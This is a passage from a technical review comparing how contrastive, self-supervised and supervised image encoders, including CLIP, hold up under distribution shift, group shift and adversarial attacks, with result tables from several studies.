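so a mid-grey of 128 becomes 222 when γ is 0.2 and 8 when γ is 5. Global shuffling cuts an image into square patches and rearranges them. Local shuffling leaves the patches in place and scrambles the pixels inside each one. Every image in a dataset gets the same γ or the same rearrangement, apparently including the labelled images that take part in the vote. The test therefore measures whether an encoder can still tell classes apart when all the data has changed in one way. That is a gentler demand than keeping a fixed classifier accurate under a change it has never met.

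On average, the two supervised encoders lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy, while the nine contrastive ones lost between 32.8% and 36.5%. Relative drops make weak models look better than they are, so the table also gives accuracies on two of the datasets, averaged over the six alterations.

| Encoder | Relative drop, all five datasets | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, altered | Cars, ordinary | Cars, altered |
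|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 39.8% | 86.4% | 59.2% | 26.8% | 13.1% |
| SimCLR-v2 | 36.5% | 85.4% | 58.5% | 17.7% | 10.1% |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 36.0% | 87.2% | 62.6% | 22.7% | 12.9% |
| Barlow Twins | 34.7% | 83.8% | 61.4% | 23.4% | 13.3% |
| MoCo-v2 (weaker version) | 32.8% | 81.4% | 58.5% | 13.1% | 8.3% |

This version of MoCo-v2 has the smallest relative drop of all eleven encoders, yet it is less accurate than the supervised encoder on both altered datasets. Its accuracy on cars was already low before the images were altered, so it could not fall far. DeepCluster-v2 on CIFAR-10 is much better evidence of robustness, since its accuracy is within a point of the supervised encoder's on the original images and 3.4 points higher on the altered ones. SimCLR-v2, which unlike DeepCluster-v2 uses negative pairs, shows no advantage on CIFAR-10.

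The researchers also fine-tuned whole networks on the altered datasets. The supervised network's average drop was 26%, compared with about 22% for MoCo-v2 and SimSiam, which used the same optimiser. The fine-tuned MoCo-v2 was also more accurate than the supervised network on ordinary car photographs, at 85.7% to 75.1%, so lower starting accuracy does not explain its smaller drop. Barlow Twins was the exception, with a drop of 29%.

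The ranking was similar for vision transformers. On CIFAR-100, the relative drop was 49.0% for a standard supervised transformer, 37.7% for DeiT (a supervised transformer with a different training recipe), 36.2% for MoCo-v3 and 33.7% for DINO. Changing the supervised recipe therefore reduced the drop more than switching from DeiT to either self-supervised model. The researchers used ready-made models, so they could not match augmentations or training length across them.

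### Altering images before pre-training

Contrastive learning did worse when the alterations came before pre-training. The researchers trained ResNet-18 encoders on altered copies of CIFAR-10 and tested them on images with the same alteration. They used the same augmentations for every encoder but varied the training length to bring accuracy on ordinary images close together. The supervised encoder trained for 30 passes through the data, DINO for 600 and the others for 200. On ordinary images, DINO reached 85% accuracy and every other encoder reached 88% to 90%.

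The supervised encoder had the smallest average drop, 16.7%. MoCo-v2 lost 20.3%, BYOL 21.1%, Barlow Twins 21.7% and DINO 25.2%. The gap was wider on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where MoCo-v2 lost an average of 28.0% over eight alterations and the supervised encoder about 11%. (The paper reports 6.65%, but its eight drops average 11.0%.) The gap was narrower for small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, where MoCo-v3 lost 16.3% under shuffling and the supervised model 14.4%.

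Cropping seems to cause most of the problem. Two crops of an ordinary photograph show parts of the same coherent scene. After a global shuffle, a crop cuts through the rearranged patches at an arbitrary place, and the two crops no longer share a layout. Supervised training can work without crops, and reached 87.7% on CIFAR-10 with no augmentation, but contrastive learning needs augmentations to create its positive pairs.

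To check this explanation, the researchers reversed the order, cropping and recolouring the images before shuffling them. MoCo-v2's average accuracy across four kinds of shuffling rose from 63.7% to 77.6%, not far below its 82.6% on ordinary images. Its relative drops in accuracy were slightly smaller than those of a supervised encoder trained with the same order. The weakness therefore comes mainly from the mismatch between augmentations and data, as we would expect from the invariance argument.

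Two other changes altered the composition of the training set without modifying individual images. One replaced CIFAR-10's training images with the same number of images from a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator. Accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images fell from 87.8% to 80.0% for the supervised encoder but only from 82.6% to 82.2% for MoCo-v2, making MoCo-v2 the more accurate of the two.

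For the other, they compared pre-training on a balanced subset of ImageNet with pre-training on an equally large subset in which some classes had over a thousand images and others as few as five. They then trained the linear classifier on balanced data. The supervised encoder lost 3.2% of its accuracy when pre-trained on the unbalanced subset, and MoCo-v2 lost 0.7%. In classes with fewer than 20 images, the supervised encoder lost 8.6% and MoCo-v2 lost nothing. MoCo-v2 trains without labels, so it is less prone to neglect rare classes. The supervised encoder was still far more accurate overall, at 44.9% to MoCo-v2's 32.1%.

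### The uniformity explanation

It is less clear why contrastive encoders held up better on altered test images. The researchers suggest that uniformity, or how evenly the embeddings are spread, may explain it. They measured this with Wang and Isola's metric, reversing the sign so that a higher number means a more even spread. On CIFAR-10, MoCo-v2's embeddings finished between 2.5 and 3, while those from cross-entropy and supervised contrastive learning stayed between 1.25 and 2.2. Images of the same class also spread further apart as MoCo-v2 trained, whereas both supervised losses drew them together. An encoder that has to distinguish individual images may keep features that label-based training discards, and some of these features may survive corruption.

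The researchers tested the idea by adding a small reward for uniformity to ordinary cross-entropy training, without positive or negative pairs. In another run, they penalised uniformity instead.

| Training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary images | Gamma distortion (γ = 5) | Local shuffling | Global shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.2% | 72.9% | 37.9% | 39.7% |
| With reward for uniformity | 94.2% | 74.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% |
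| With penalty for uniformity | 94.6% | 71.5% | 36.2% | 37.9% |

Accuracy on altered images moved in the predicted direction every time, while accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. This is decent evidence that uniformity helps, although it comes from one small network on one dataset. It also shows that supervised training can get some of the benefit without a contrastive loss over pairs. The result fits poorly with the geometric argument that compact classes should help. Gupta and colleagues argue that uniformity also makes contrastive encoders easier to attack, so it may improve robustness to corruptions while reducing robustness to adversarial inputs.

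The movement of the class means may also predict accuracy. Alvandi and Rezaei found that it still predicted accuracy when they treated an encoder's pre-training data as unknown and estimated the means by clustering.

### Is the encoder at fault, or the classifier?

A classifier can fail on shifted data because its encoder has lost the necessary information, or because its final layer relies on the wrong part of what the encoder kept. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, separated these two causes. They trained each encoder on the original data, froze it, and then trained two linear classifiers on its output, one using the original data, as usual, and the other using a small amount of labelled shifted data. If the second classifier does much better on shifted data, the encoder had kept the information and the first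 classifier failed to use it.

Shi and colleagues compared supervised learning with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam, and with four autoencoders, which compress an image and learn to reconstruct it. Within each experiment, all models used the same augmentations and basic encoder architecture.

Shi and colleagues' simplest dataset joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. In training, a 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a plane, so a model can identify the photographed object from the digit alone. In the shifted data, the pairing is random. A second synthetic dataset ties the shape of a drawn object to its colour in the same way. The real data are tissue scans from different hospitals (Camelyon17) and satellite images from different continents (FMoW). They also made harder versions of both by choosing training images so that the hospital or continent predicted the label perfectly.

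The table gives accuracy on shifted data, with the three self-supervised methods averaged. The FMoW figures are for the region where each model did worst.

| Shifted data | Supervised, original classifier | Self-supervised, original classifier | Supervised, retrained classifier | Self-supervised, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and photograph (naming the photograph) | 50.7% | 51.3% | 51.5% | 86.1% |
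| Coloured shapes (naming the shape) | 33.3% | 33.4% | 44.0% | 82.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 79.4% | 81.0% | 86.8% | 89.8% |
| Camelyon17, label predictable from hospital | 67.5% | 76.8% | 73.4% | 80.9% |
| FMoW | 28.7% | 22.3% | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| FMoW, label predictable from continent | 20.4% | 19.7% | 25.7% | 26.9% |

On both synthetic datasets, the original classifiers did no better than chance with either kind of encoder. The self-supervised encoders had kept the information about photographs and shapes, but a classifier could use it only after retraining on labelled examples from the shifted data. The supervised encoders had mostly lost this information, but only when the misleading clue predicted the label perfectly. When colour predicted shape imperfectly, a retrained classifier could recover the shape from the supervised encoder too.

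The results on real data are more modest. Self-supervised encoders led the supervised model by a few points on Camelyon17 and trailed it by about six on FMoW. On FMoW, the supervised model's accuracy fell by 37.7 points from about 73%, while that of the self-supervised models fell by 9.1 points from about 39%. Shi and colleagues therefore describe supervised learning as much more sensitive to the shift, but the supervised model had far more accuracy to lose and was still more accurate afterwards.

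The best result for self-supervised learning in ordinary use is its nine-point lead on the harder version of Camelyon17, where even the original classifier benefited. But the methods varied widely on that test, with SimCLR reaching 85.8% and BYOL 74.8% when their classifiers were retrained. The autoencoders averaged 83.1%, higher than the average for the self-supervised methods, so learning without labels may matter more here than learning from pairs.

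The FMoW result may also depend on which images are used for pre-training. Shi and colleagues trained their encoders on the satellite images themselves. *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness* (2022) used encoders pre-trained on ImageNet and found that self-supervised pre-training had a clear advantage on FMoW. It brought vision transformers little benefit on DomainNet or on iWildCam's wildlife photographs. For recognising objects under shift, the paper recommends supervised pre-training on as much data as possible, with self-supervised models as an alternative when data is scarce.

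### Keeping the labels and changing the loss

Khosla and colleagues compared supervised contrastive learning with cross-entropy, using the same labels for both. They tested on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet's test images. The usual score is mean corruption error, which is 100 for AlexNet, an early image network, and lower for better models.

The contrastive loss reduced this score from 68.6 to 67.2 for a ResNet-50 and from 52.4 to 50.6 for the larger ResNet-200. The contrastive models were also slightly more accurate on ordinary images, by 1.1 and 0.5 points, which could account for some of the gain. But a second score, which counts only the extra errors that corruption causes, also fell, from 96.2 to 94.6 for the ResNet-50 and from 69.1 to 66.5 for the ResNet-200.

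This is one of the better-controlled comparisons. For their main accuracy results, Khosla and colleagues used the same augmentations for both losses at each network size. The contrastive ResNet-50 trained for 350 passes through the data, but more training would not have helped cross-entropy, whose accuracy on ordinary images fell from 77.6% to 77.0% with up to 1,400 passes. So the loss itself probably helps slightly against corruptions. The larger network helped far more, cutting the cross-entropy model's error by 16 points.

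Combining contrastive and cross-entropy losses may work better than using either alone. *A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports that adding a self-supervised contrastive loss to cross-entropy raised accuracy by 4.38% on ImageNet-R and 5.18% on ImageNet-A. Every contrastive approach except self-supervised contrastive learning alone beat cross-entropy on both datasets.

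### Tests of newer encoders

Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2022 and use networks that are small by current standards. A later test supports the general direction of their results but weakens the case for the contrastive loss. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes and gradually add 14 kinds of change, such as snow, fog, or the style of a cartoon or tattoo. It scored each model by how much its error grew, relative to AlexNet's.

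Among transformers of one size trained only on ImageNet, a basic supervised model scored 0.93 (lower is better), MoCo-v3 scored 0.67, and fine-tuned DINO scored 0.64 or 0.68 (the paper's tables differ). Pre-training the supervised model on a larger version of ImageNet improved its score only to 0.72, so Dünkel and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pre-training helps more than extra labelled data. But DeiT-3, a supervised model of the same size with a modern training recipe, scored 0.61 using ImageNet alone. At the strongest setting, DeiT-3 and MoCo-v3 were both 79% accurate.

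The classifier mattered here too. DINO with a linear probe scored only 0.85, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 71% at the strongest setting, about as much as the basic supervised model's (87% to 69%). Much of DINO's apparent robustness in this test therefore depended on fine-tuning with labels.

Results also depend heavily on the shift. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) measured the effective robustness of 55 models with many kinds of pre-training, all fine-tuned on ImageNet. On ImageNet-Sketch, some did much better than their ordinary accuracy predicted, but on ImageNetV2 none beat the prediction by more than 1.80%. SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV also show little effective robustness.

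Larger image-only encoders have since become much stronger on natural shifts. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a seven-billion-parameter successor to DINO and compares linear probes on frozen encoders. SigLIP 2 and PE, two of the strongest competitors, were trained on captioned images.

| Encoder | Training data | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
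| DINOv3 | Images | 88.4% | 81.4% | 91.1% | 79.0% | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 87.3% | 79.5% | 81.1% | 66.4% | 24.1 |
| Web-DINO | Images | 85.9% | 77.1% | 75.6% | 69.7% | 31.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and captions | 89.1% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 78.6% | 30.0 |
| PE | Images and captions | 89.3% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 80.2% | 22.7 |

DINOv3 is only about one point better than DINOv2 on ImageNet, but 10 points better on ImageNet-R and almost 13 on ObjectNet. An encoder can therefore match caption-trained models on most shifts without seeing any text. The cause is hard to identify because these models differ in size, data and training method. Size alone is not enough, since Web-DINO also has seven billion parameters and does much worse. DINOv3 is also not clear evidence for contrastive learning, because researchers disagree about whether DINO's method counts as contrastive.

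A small version of DINOv3 also did well on data very different from photographs. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift* (2026) compares it with a supervised transformer of similar size at recognising human activities from radar signals. When the test data came from a different dataset, DINOv3 was 8.5 points more accurate on average (about 66% versus 58%). The researchers adapted both encoders in the same ways, but the supervised one was trained on ImageNet, while DINOv3 was trained to imitate the seven-billion-parameter model. The gap therefore combines the effects of the training method and the much larger teacher.

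The evidence is stronger for choosing contrastive learning over other self-supervised methods. *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) trained models on one set of disaster images and tested them on another. SimCLR did best on the new set when labels were scarce, and MoCo and DINO stayed fairly stable. Methods that learn by restoring missing parts or colours of an image generally lost more accuracy.

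Training on unlabelled images of the shift may help more than any of these choices. *Self-Soupervision* (2026) describes averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models, some of which have had extra self-supervised training. Extra training without shifted images improved results by 0.9% on both ImageNet-C and LAION-C, a newer set of corruptions. Extra training on corrupted images from the same source as the test images, but not the test images themselves, raised the gains to 3.5% on ImageNet-C and 7% on LAION-C. Training on one set of corruptions also helped with the other.

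## Does the robustness of CLIP come from its contrastive loss?

CLIP's robustness to natural shifts comes mainly from its training images, since training on the same images without its contrastive loss gives much the same robustness. The loss may help when captions are detailed. Contrastive training also helps when researchers choose pairs that cancel a misleading clue.

When OpenAI released CLIP in 2021, years of research had produced no training technique that improved robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. CLIP improved it on both, and even more on drawings. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* that one of OpenAI's CLIP models scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. They estimate that an ordinary model with 68% on ImageNet would get only about 14% of the sketches right.

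### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues considered five differences between CLIP and ordinary ImageNet models: the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. OpenAI had already found that the design and size of the network did not affect robustness.

The number of images was the easiest explanation to rule out. Earlier work had shown that a model trained on a random part of a dataset loses accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images, and stays on the line that relates the two accuracies in ordinary models. CLIP's 400 million images raised its accuracy, but their number does not explain its effective robustness, which is its accuracy on shifted data beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts.

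To test the effects of the text and the loss, Fang and colleagues needed images with both labels and captions. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they retrieved the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written there. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, covers 463,622 of ImageNet's training images. The text is untidy (one photograph of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night"), but it includes the class name for 94% of the images.

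They then trained the same ResNet-50 encoder in two ways, with CLIP's contrastive loss on the captions and with cross-entropy on the labels. In another CLIP run, they replaced the captions with stock phrases such as "a photo of a payphone". These phrases contain no more information than the labels, so this run comes closest to isolating the effect of the loss.

| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
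|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| CLIP with captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Labels, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| CLIP with stock phrases, all images | 50.5% | 39.6% | 17.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |

At similar ImageNet accuracy, the two kinds of model seem about equally robust. On ImageNet and two of the shifted sets, CLIP with captions scored between the classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of the images. It was less accurate than both classifiers on sketches and more accurate than both on ObjectNet. CLIP with stock phrases was slightly more accurate than the label-trained classifier on ImageNet but less accurate on all four shifted sets. The two methods used different optimisers and training lengths, so small gaps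 mean little, but neither version of CLIP showed a robustness gain like that of OpenAI's CLIP.

Because 463,622 captions may be too few to learn language from, Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the frozen text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had been trained on 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

The next experiments used different images, from YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr photographs with English titles or descriptions. A CLIP model trained on this set reached 37.9% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. Fang and colleagues compared it with a model that used hardly any language. They started from a SimCLR encoder trained on the photographs alone, searched the captions for names of ImageNet classes, and fine-tuned the encoder with cross-entropy on the 1.7 million photographs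 whose text named exactly one class. This model reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, so each model kept about 53% of its accuracy under shift.

Going by the table above, a label-trained ImageNet-Captions classifier that scores 36% to 38% on ImageNet would average about 14% or 15% on the four shifted sets. If the YFCC averages cover the same four sets, switching to YFCC images added roughly four or five points under either training method.

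This comparison rules out language as the cause, but it doesn't rule out the contrastive loss, because SimCLR is contrastive too. A classifier trained from scratch on the 1.7 million labelled photographs would have been a better test, but the from-scratch runs that Fang and colleagues list reached at most 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet, too low to compare with CLIP.

The better evidence about the loss comes from the stock-phrase run and the low effective robustness of SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which train on ImageNet's images without captions. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image and uses no contrastive loss, had more effective robustness than those three but much less than CLIP.

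The remaining possible explanation was the prompts. In over a hundred trials with a trained CLIP model, Fang and colleagues varied the class names, the number of templates and the templates themselves, and surrounded the class name with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses has the same effect. If a classifier with 60% accuracy on ImageNet and 50% on a shifted set guesses half the time, its scores fall to about 30% and 25%. Ordinary models with low accuracy lose a larger share of their accuracy under shift, so the half-guessing classifier can score above the trend line for ordinary models even though guessing made it less accurate on both sets.

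Fang and colleagues conclude that the training images account for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. They argue convincingly that the loss contributes little, at least with captions like Flickr's. Their evidence is less informative about the images, because they do not identify which properties CLIP's images have that ImageNet's lack.

### What CLIP's images contain

CLIP may be robust because its training data included the test images or close copies of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked this on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP. The collection contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, whereas ImageNet's training set contains near duplicates of only 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had no close match in the collection and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

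They then removed the close matches and retrained CLIP from scratch. They first reduced LAION to about 200 million images and added ImageNet's training set. For each test sketch, they then deleted every web image that was more similar to the sketch than the most similar ImageNet training image, which removed 8.3 million images in total. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still about 30 points above the 14% they expected of an ordinary model. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

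Near copies therefore explain little. But the procedure deletes only images that closely resemble a particular test image, so it leaves many other drawings in the training set. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tried to remove all renditions, such as drawings and paintings. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. They found that at least 6.4% of one of the earlier study's cleaned training sets consisted of renditions.

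They used the classifier to select 57 million natural photographs for training and to clean the test sets, several of which mixed the two styles. The table shows CLIP's average accuracy on the cleaned test sets after training on 57 million images of each kind.

| Training images | Tests with photographs | Tests with renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
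| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it is trained without them. The proportion lost barely changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so more photographs probably wouldn't close the gap. The true loss may be slightly greater, since the classifier used to filter out renditions was tuned to 98% precision and probably missed some.

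The two studies by this group reach different conclusions about drawings, and the later one has the better test, but it doesn't explain all of CLIP's advantage. The model trained only on photographs kept CLIP's full effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist mostly of photographs. A plausible reason is that photographs from the web are more varied than ImageNet's, but neither study tested this directly by changing how varied the training photographs were.

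### How detailed captions could help

In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) dispute that data is the only cause of CLIP's robustness. They prove that a contrastive loss on images and captions can favour features that still predict the label after a distribution shift, if the captions are detailed enough.

Their first example is a set of cow photographs taken mostly on grass. Cows vary a lot and grass varies little, so a supervised classifier finds it easier to learn the grass. In the mathematical version there are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. Each image has a core feature c (the animal), which varies around y with variance σ², and a background feature b, which stays close to 1 or −1. The background agrees with the label in a share p of the training images but is random in the test images.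 For simple linear encoders, the similarity between an image and the prompt for label y is approximately

(1 + σ²) · y · c + (2p − 1) · y · b

If σ is 1 and p is close to 1, the animal has a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1. When the background is misleading, the animal adds 2 on average towards the right answer and the background subtracts 1, leaving a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2. The model is then right 69% of the time. When the background agrees, the mean is 3 and the model is right 93% of the time. Average accuracy is 81%, close to the 84% that a model relying on the animal alone would reach. Under similar assumptions, a supervised classifier gets at most a third of the misleading images right.

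False negative pairs are the reason the model gives the animal more weight as its variance grows. For example, CLIP treats a photograph of one cow and the caption of another as a negative pair. Differences between the cows help to tell the two photographs apart, while the grass doesn't because it looks much the same in both. False negatives are usually a defect of training without labels, but in Xue and colleagues' account they make the model more robust.

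The paper's second example concerns details that appear in other classes. If every photograph in the "tree" class shows green leaves, a supervised classifier may treat green as part of being a tree. CLIP can learn that trees need not be green from a photograph of a wolf in front of a bare tree, if the caption mentions the tree. However, the theorem can require many classes. For example, if the misleading feature is ten times as strong as the real one and other classes show each feature at a third of its usual strength, supervised accuracy is at most 60%, but the paper's formula guarantees 100% accuracy for CLIP only when there are about 3,600 classes or more.

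Both mechanisms need captions that mention the relevant details. If the captions are just labels, the advantage disappears. Fang and colleagues' stock-phrase run used such captions, and CLIP had no advantage there.

Xue and colleagues' experiments support the mechanisms but do not show that they matter much in practice. For the main test on real images, the researchers trained only a small three-layer network on top of frozen encoders, using two sets of captioned images. CLIP's loss gave higher effective robustness than cross-entropy but lower accuracy on unshifted images, so the two had similar accuracy on shifted images. Replacing the captions with labels reduced robustness, as did removing the false negative pairs in a separate experiment that trained whole encoders.

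The two positions are compatible. Flickr titles such as "Reflected Duck" rarely describe how one duck differs from another, so Fang and colleagues' captions may not have been detailed enough for the loss to help. Their result is still evidence against the loss as the explanation for the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP, which was also trained on unedited web captions. Xue and colleagues' result matters more for future models trained on detailed captions.

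Their theory also requires zero-shot classification, because a classifier trained on labelled embeddings would go back to relying on the grass. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) compares 89 models on images in which misleading features are strong or weak. It similarly reports that CLIP's effective robustness fell considerably when a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels replaced the text prompts.

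### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

Researchers designed most of these test sets to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet models, so they may miss weaknesses particular to CLIP. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) made this objection and introduced a test called CounterAnimal. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal as two groups of photographs from iNaturalist, an app for recording wildlife. The photographs cover 45 kinds of animal, with one group showing them in common surroundings and the other in unusual ones.

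CLIP models with different designs and training data were all noticeably less accurate on the unusual group, though larger models and better training data reduced the drop. ImageNet models lost little accuracy, and some were more robust than CLIP. Wang and colleagues also argue theoretically that CLIP's objective cannot add robustness. This contradicts Xue and colleagues, unless real captions contain too little detail to help.

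CounterAnimal targets backgrounds that CLIP tends to rely on, so it is no more neutral than the earlier tests. Its results show that CLIP's advantage depends on which distribution shift is tested, but not that ImageNet models are more robust in general.

Later work also questions how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) finds a gap of more than five points between the two groups for every CLIP model it plots, and argues that backgrounds alone cannot explain these gaps. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes many of the errors to viewpoint, the animal's size in the picture and confusion between similar species. Its benchmark separates these causes by placing objects from 33 classes against the same set of backgrounds.

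Image-text encoders also have weaknesses unrelated to backgrounds. *From What to How* (2025) examined several sizes of CLIP and found over 220 failures on ImageNet classes. CLIP resisted misleading visual clues better than linear classifiers did, but it did much worse when a class name was ambiguous ("crane" can be a bird or a machine) or when an image contained writing. The text encoder that lets CLIP classify without labels thus introduces its own errors. Larger versions made fewer mistakes of every kind.

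### When the average hides a failing group

Both of CounterAnimal's groups could occur in ordinary use, but the unusual one is rarer. Researchers say a classifier has poor robustness to group shift when it does well on average but badly on one such group. They usually measure this with worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

Waterbirds, a standard test, combines pictures of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water and land. Its training set has 1,057 waterbirds over water and 56 over land. A classifier that got 99% of the waterbirds over water right and 10% of those over land would still get 94.5% of these waterbirds right overall.

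CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, so it may not have learned this particular imbalance, but the background still affects its accuracy. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds over water and 70.1% over land. Other CLIP models and test set-ups give a much larger gap.

Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, tested 11 pre-trained models on nine datasets with known groups. In zero-shot classification, a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder averaged 86.7% accuracy on Living-17, whose classes each combine several kinds of animal, but only 6.0% on the worst group. They highlight this gap of 80.7 points, but they attribute it to CelebA in their introduction and to Living-17 in their results table. A larger CLIP model had a slightly wider gap on Living-17, 82.6 points, with 4.0%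 on its worst group.

The obvious fix is to train a classifier on CLIP's embeddings. Zhang and Ré tried a linear probe and an adapter, which is a small two-layer network that changes the embeddings before CLIP compares them with the class names. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the ResNet-50 model, with average accuracy in brackets. The task in CelebA is to classify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare. CIFAR-10.02 combines images from two sources.

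| Classifier | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6% (92.2%) | 74.0% (81.9%) | 6.0% (86.7%) | 39.1% (69.9%) |
| Linear probe | 7.9% (93.5%) | 11.9% (94.7%) | 53.3% (90.8%) | 51.3% (77.7%) |
| Ordinary adapter | 60.8% (96.0%) | 36.1% (94.2%) | 70.7% (94.0%) | 68.8% (86.0%) |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7% (89.4%) | 90.0% (90.7%) | 62.0% (90.9%) | 60.7% (80.9%) |

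The linear probe raised average accuracy on all four datasets, but on CelebA it cut worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 11.9%. The results in the last row come from the same frozen embeddings, so CLIP's encoder had kept much of the information needed to classify the rare groups, but the linear probe did not use it.

### Choosing the pairs

Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapter differs from the ordinary adapter in its training pairs. Each anchor is an image that zero-shot CLIP misclassifies. Its positives are images of the same class that CLIP classifies correctly, and its negatives are the most similar images from other classes. Anchors and positives therefore tend to come from different groups within a class, and the loss pulls those groups together. A cross-entropy loss also keeps each image's embedding close to the embedding of its class name.

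Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, had used a similar idea to train whole networks without CLIP. They first train an ordinary classifier. Because it tends to rely on the misleading clue, its predictions serve as a guess about that clue. On Waterbirds, for example, an image that it labels "waterbird" probably has water in the background. They then train a second network with these pairs:

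- positive pairs have the same class but different predictions, such as a waterbird over water and a waterbird over land
- negative pairs have different classes but the same prediction, such as a waterbird over water and a landbird over water

The background differs within the positive pairs and matches within the negative ones, so an encoder that relies on it gets a high loss. Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound that connects this aim to group robustness. For each class,

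worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B · C · d + sampling error

Here d is the largest average distance between the embeddings of two groups in the class, B limits the size of the final layer's weights, and C is the maximum rate at which the loss changes with the classifier's output. Pulling the groups together reduces d and so tightens the bound.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 88.5% on Waterbirds, and from 47.7% to 88.8% on CelebA. A method that needs group labels for every training image did only slightly better, reaching 89.9% and 88.9%. But average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 89.9% on CelebA.

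Zhang and colleagues also ran supervised contrastive learning with pairs chosen by class alone. Worst-group accuracy was 62.3% on Waterbirds, no better than with ordinary training, and 61.5% on CelebA, so most of the benefit came from the choice of pairs. When pairs are chosen only by class, an encoder can still use the background to separate a waterbird over water from a landbird over land.

Which adapter works better depends on the dataset. The contrastive adapter did best on Waterbirds and CelebA, where much of the training data contains a misleading clue. The ordinary adapter had higher accuracy, both on average and on the worst group, on CIFAR-10.02 and on Living-17, whose groups are about equal in size. Zhang and Ré also used group labels on a validation set to choose their settings, so their method still requires knowing in advance which groups might fail.

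## Are contrastively trained image models harder to fool?

Contrastive training on ordinary images does not make a classifier hard to fool. Encoders that learn without labels are usually easier to fool than supervised ones, although some ImageNet encoders are exceptions. These differences appear mainly under weak attacks or very small perturbation limits. Gupta and colleagues found that PGD attacks reduced both kinds of classifier to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the usual perturbation limit for CIFAR images. Two papers report more encouraging results, but neither used attacks strong enough to support them.

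### Matched tests on small images

The best-controlled comparison is also by Gupta and colleagues. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers with cross-entropy, supervised contrastive learning and self-supervised contrastive learning, first on CIFAR-10 and then on CIFAR-100. They trained every network for 1,000 passes through the data and used the same augmentations, except that the cross-entropy networks got weaker colour changes. The table gives averages over five runs.

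| Data and training | Ordinary images | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, ℓ2 limit of 0.25 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 95.4% | 29.6% | 15.7% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 38.8% | 18.4% | 24.3% |
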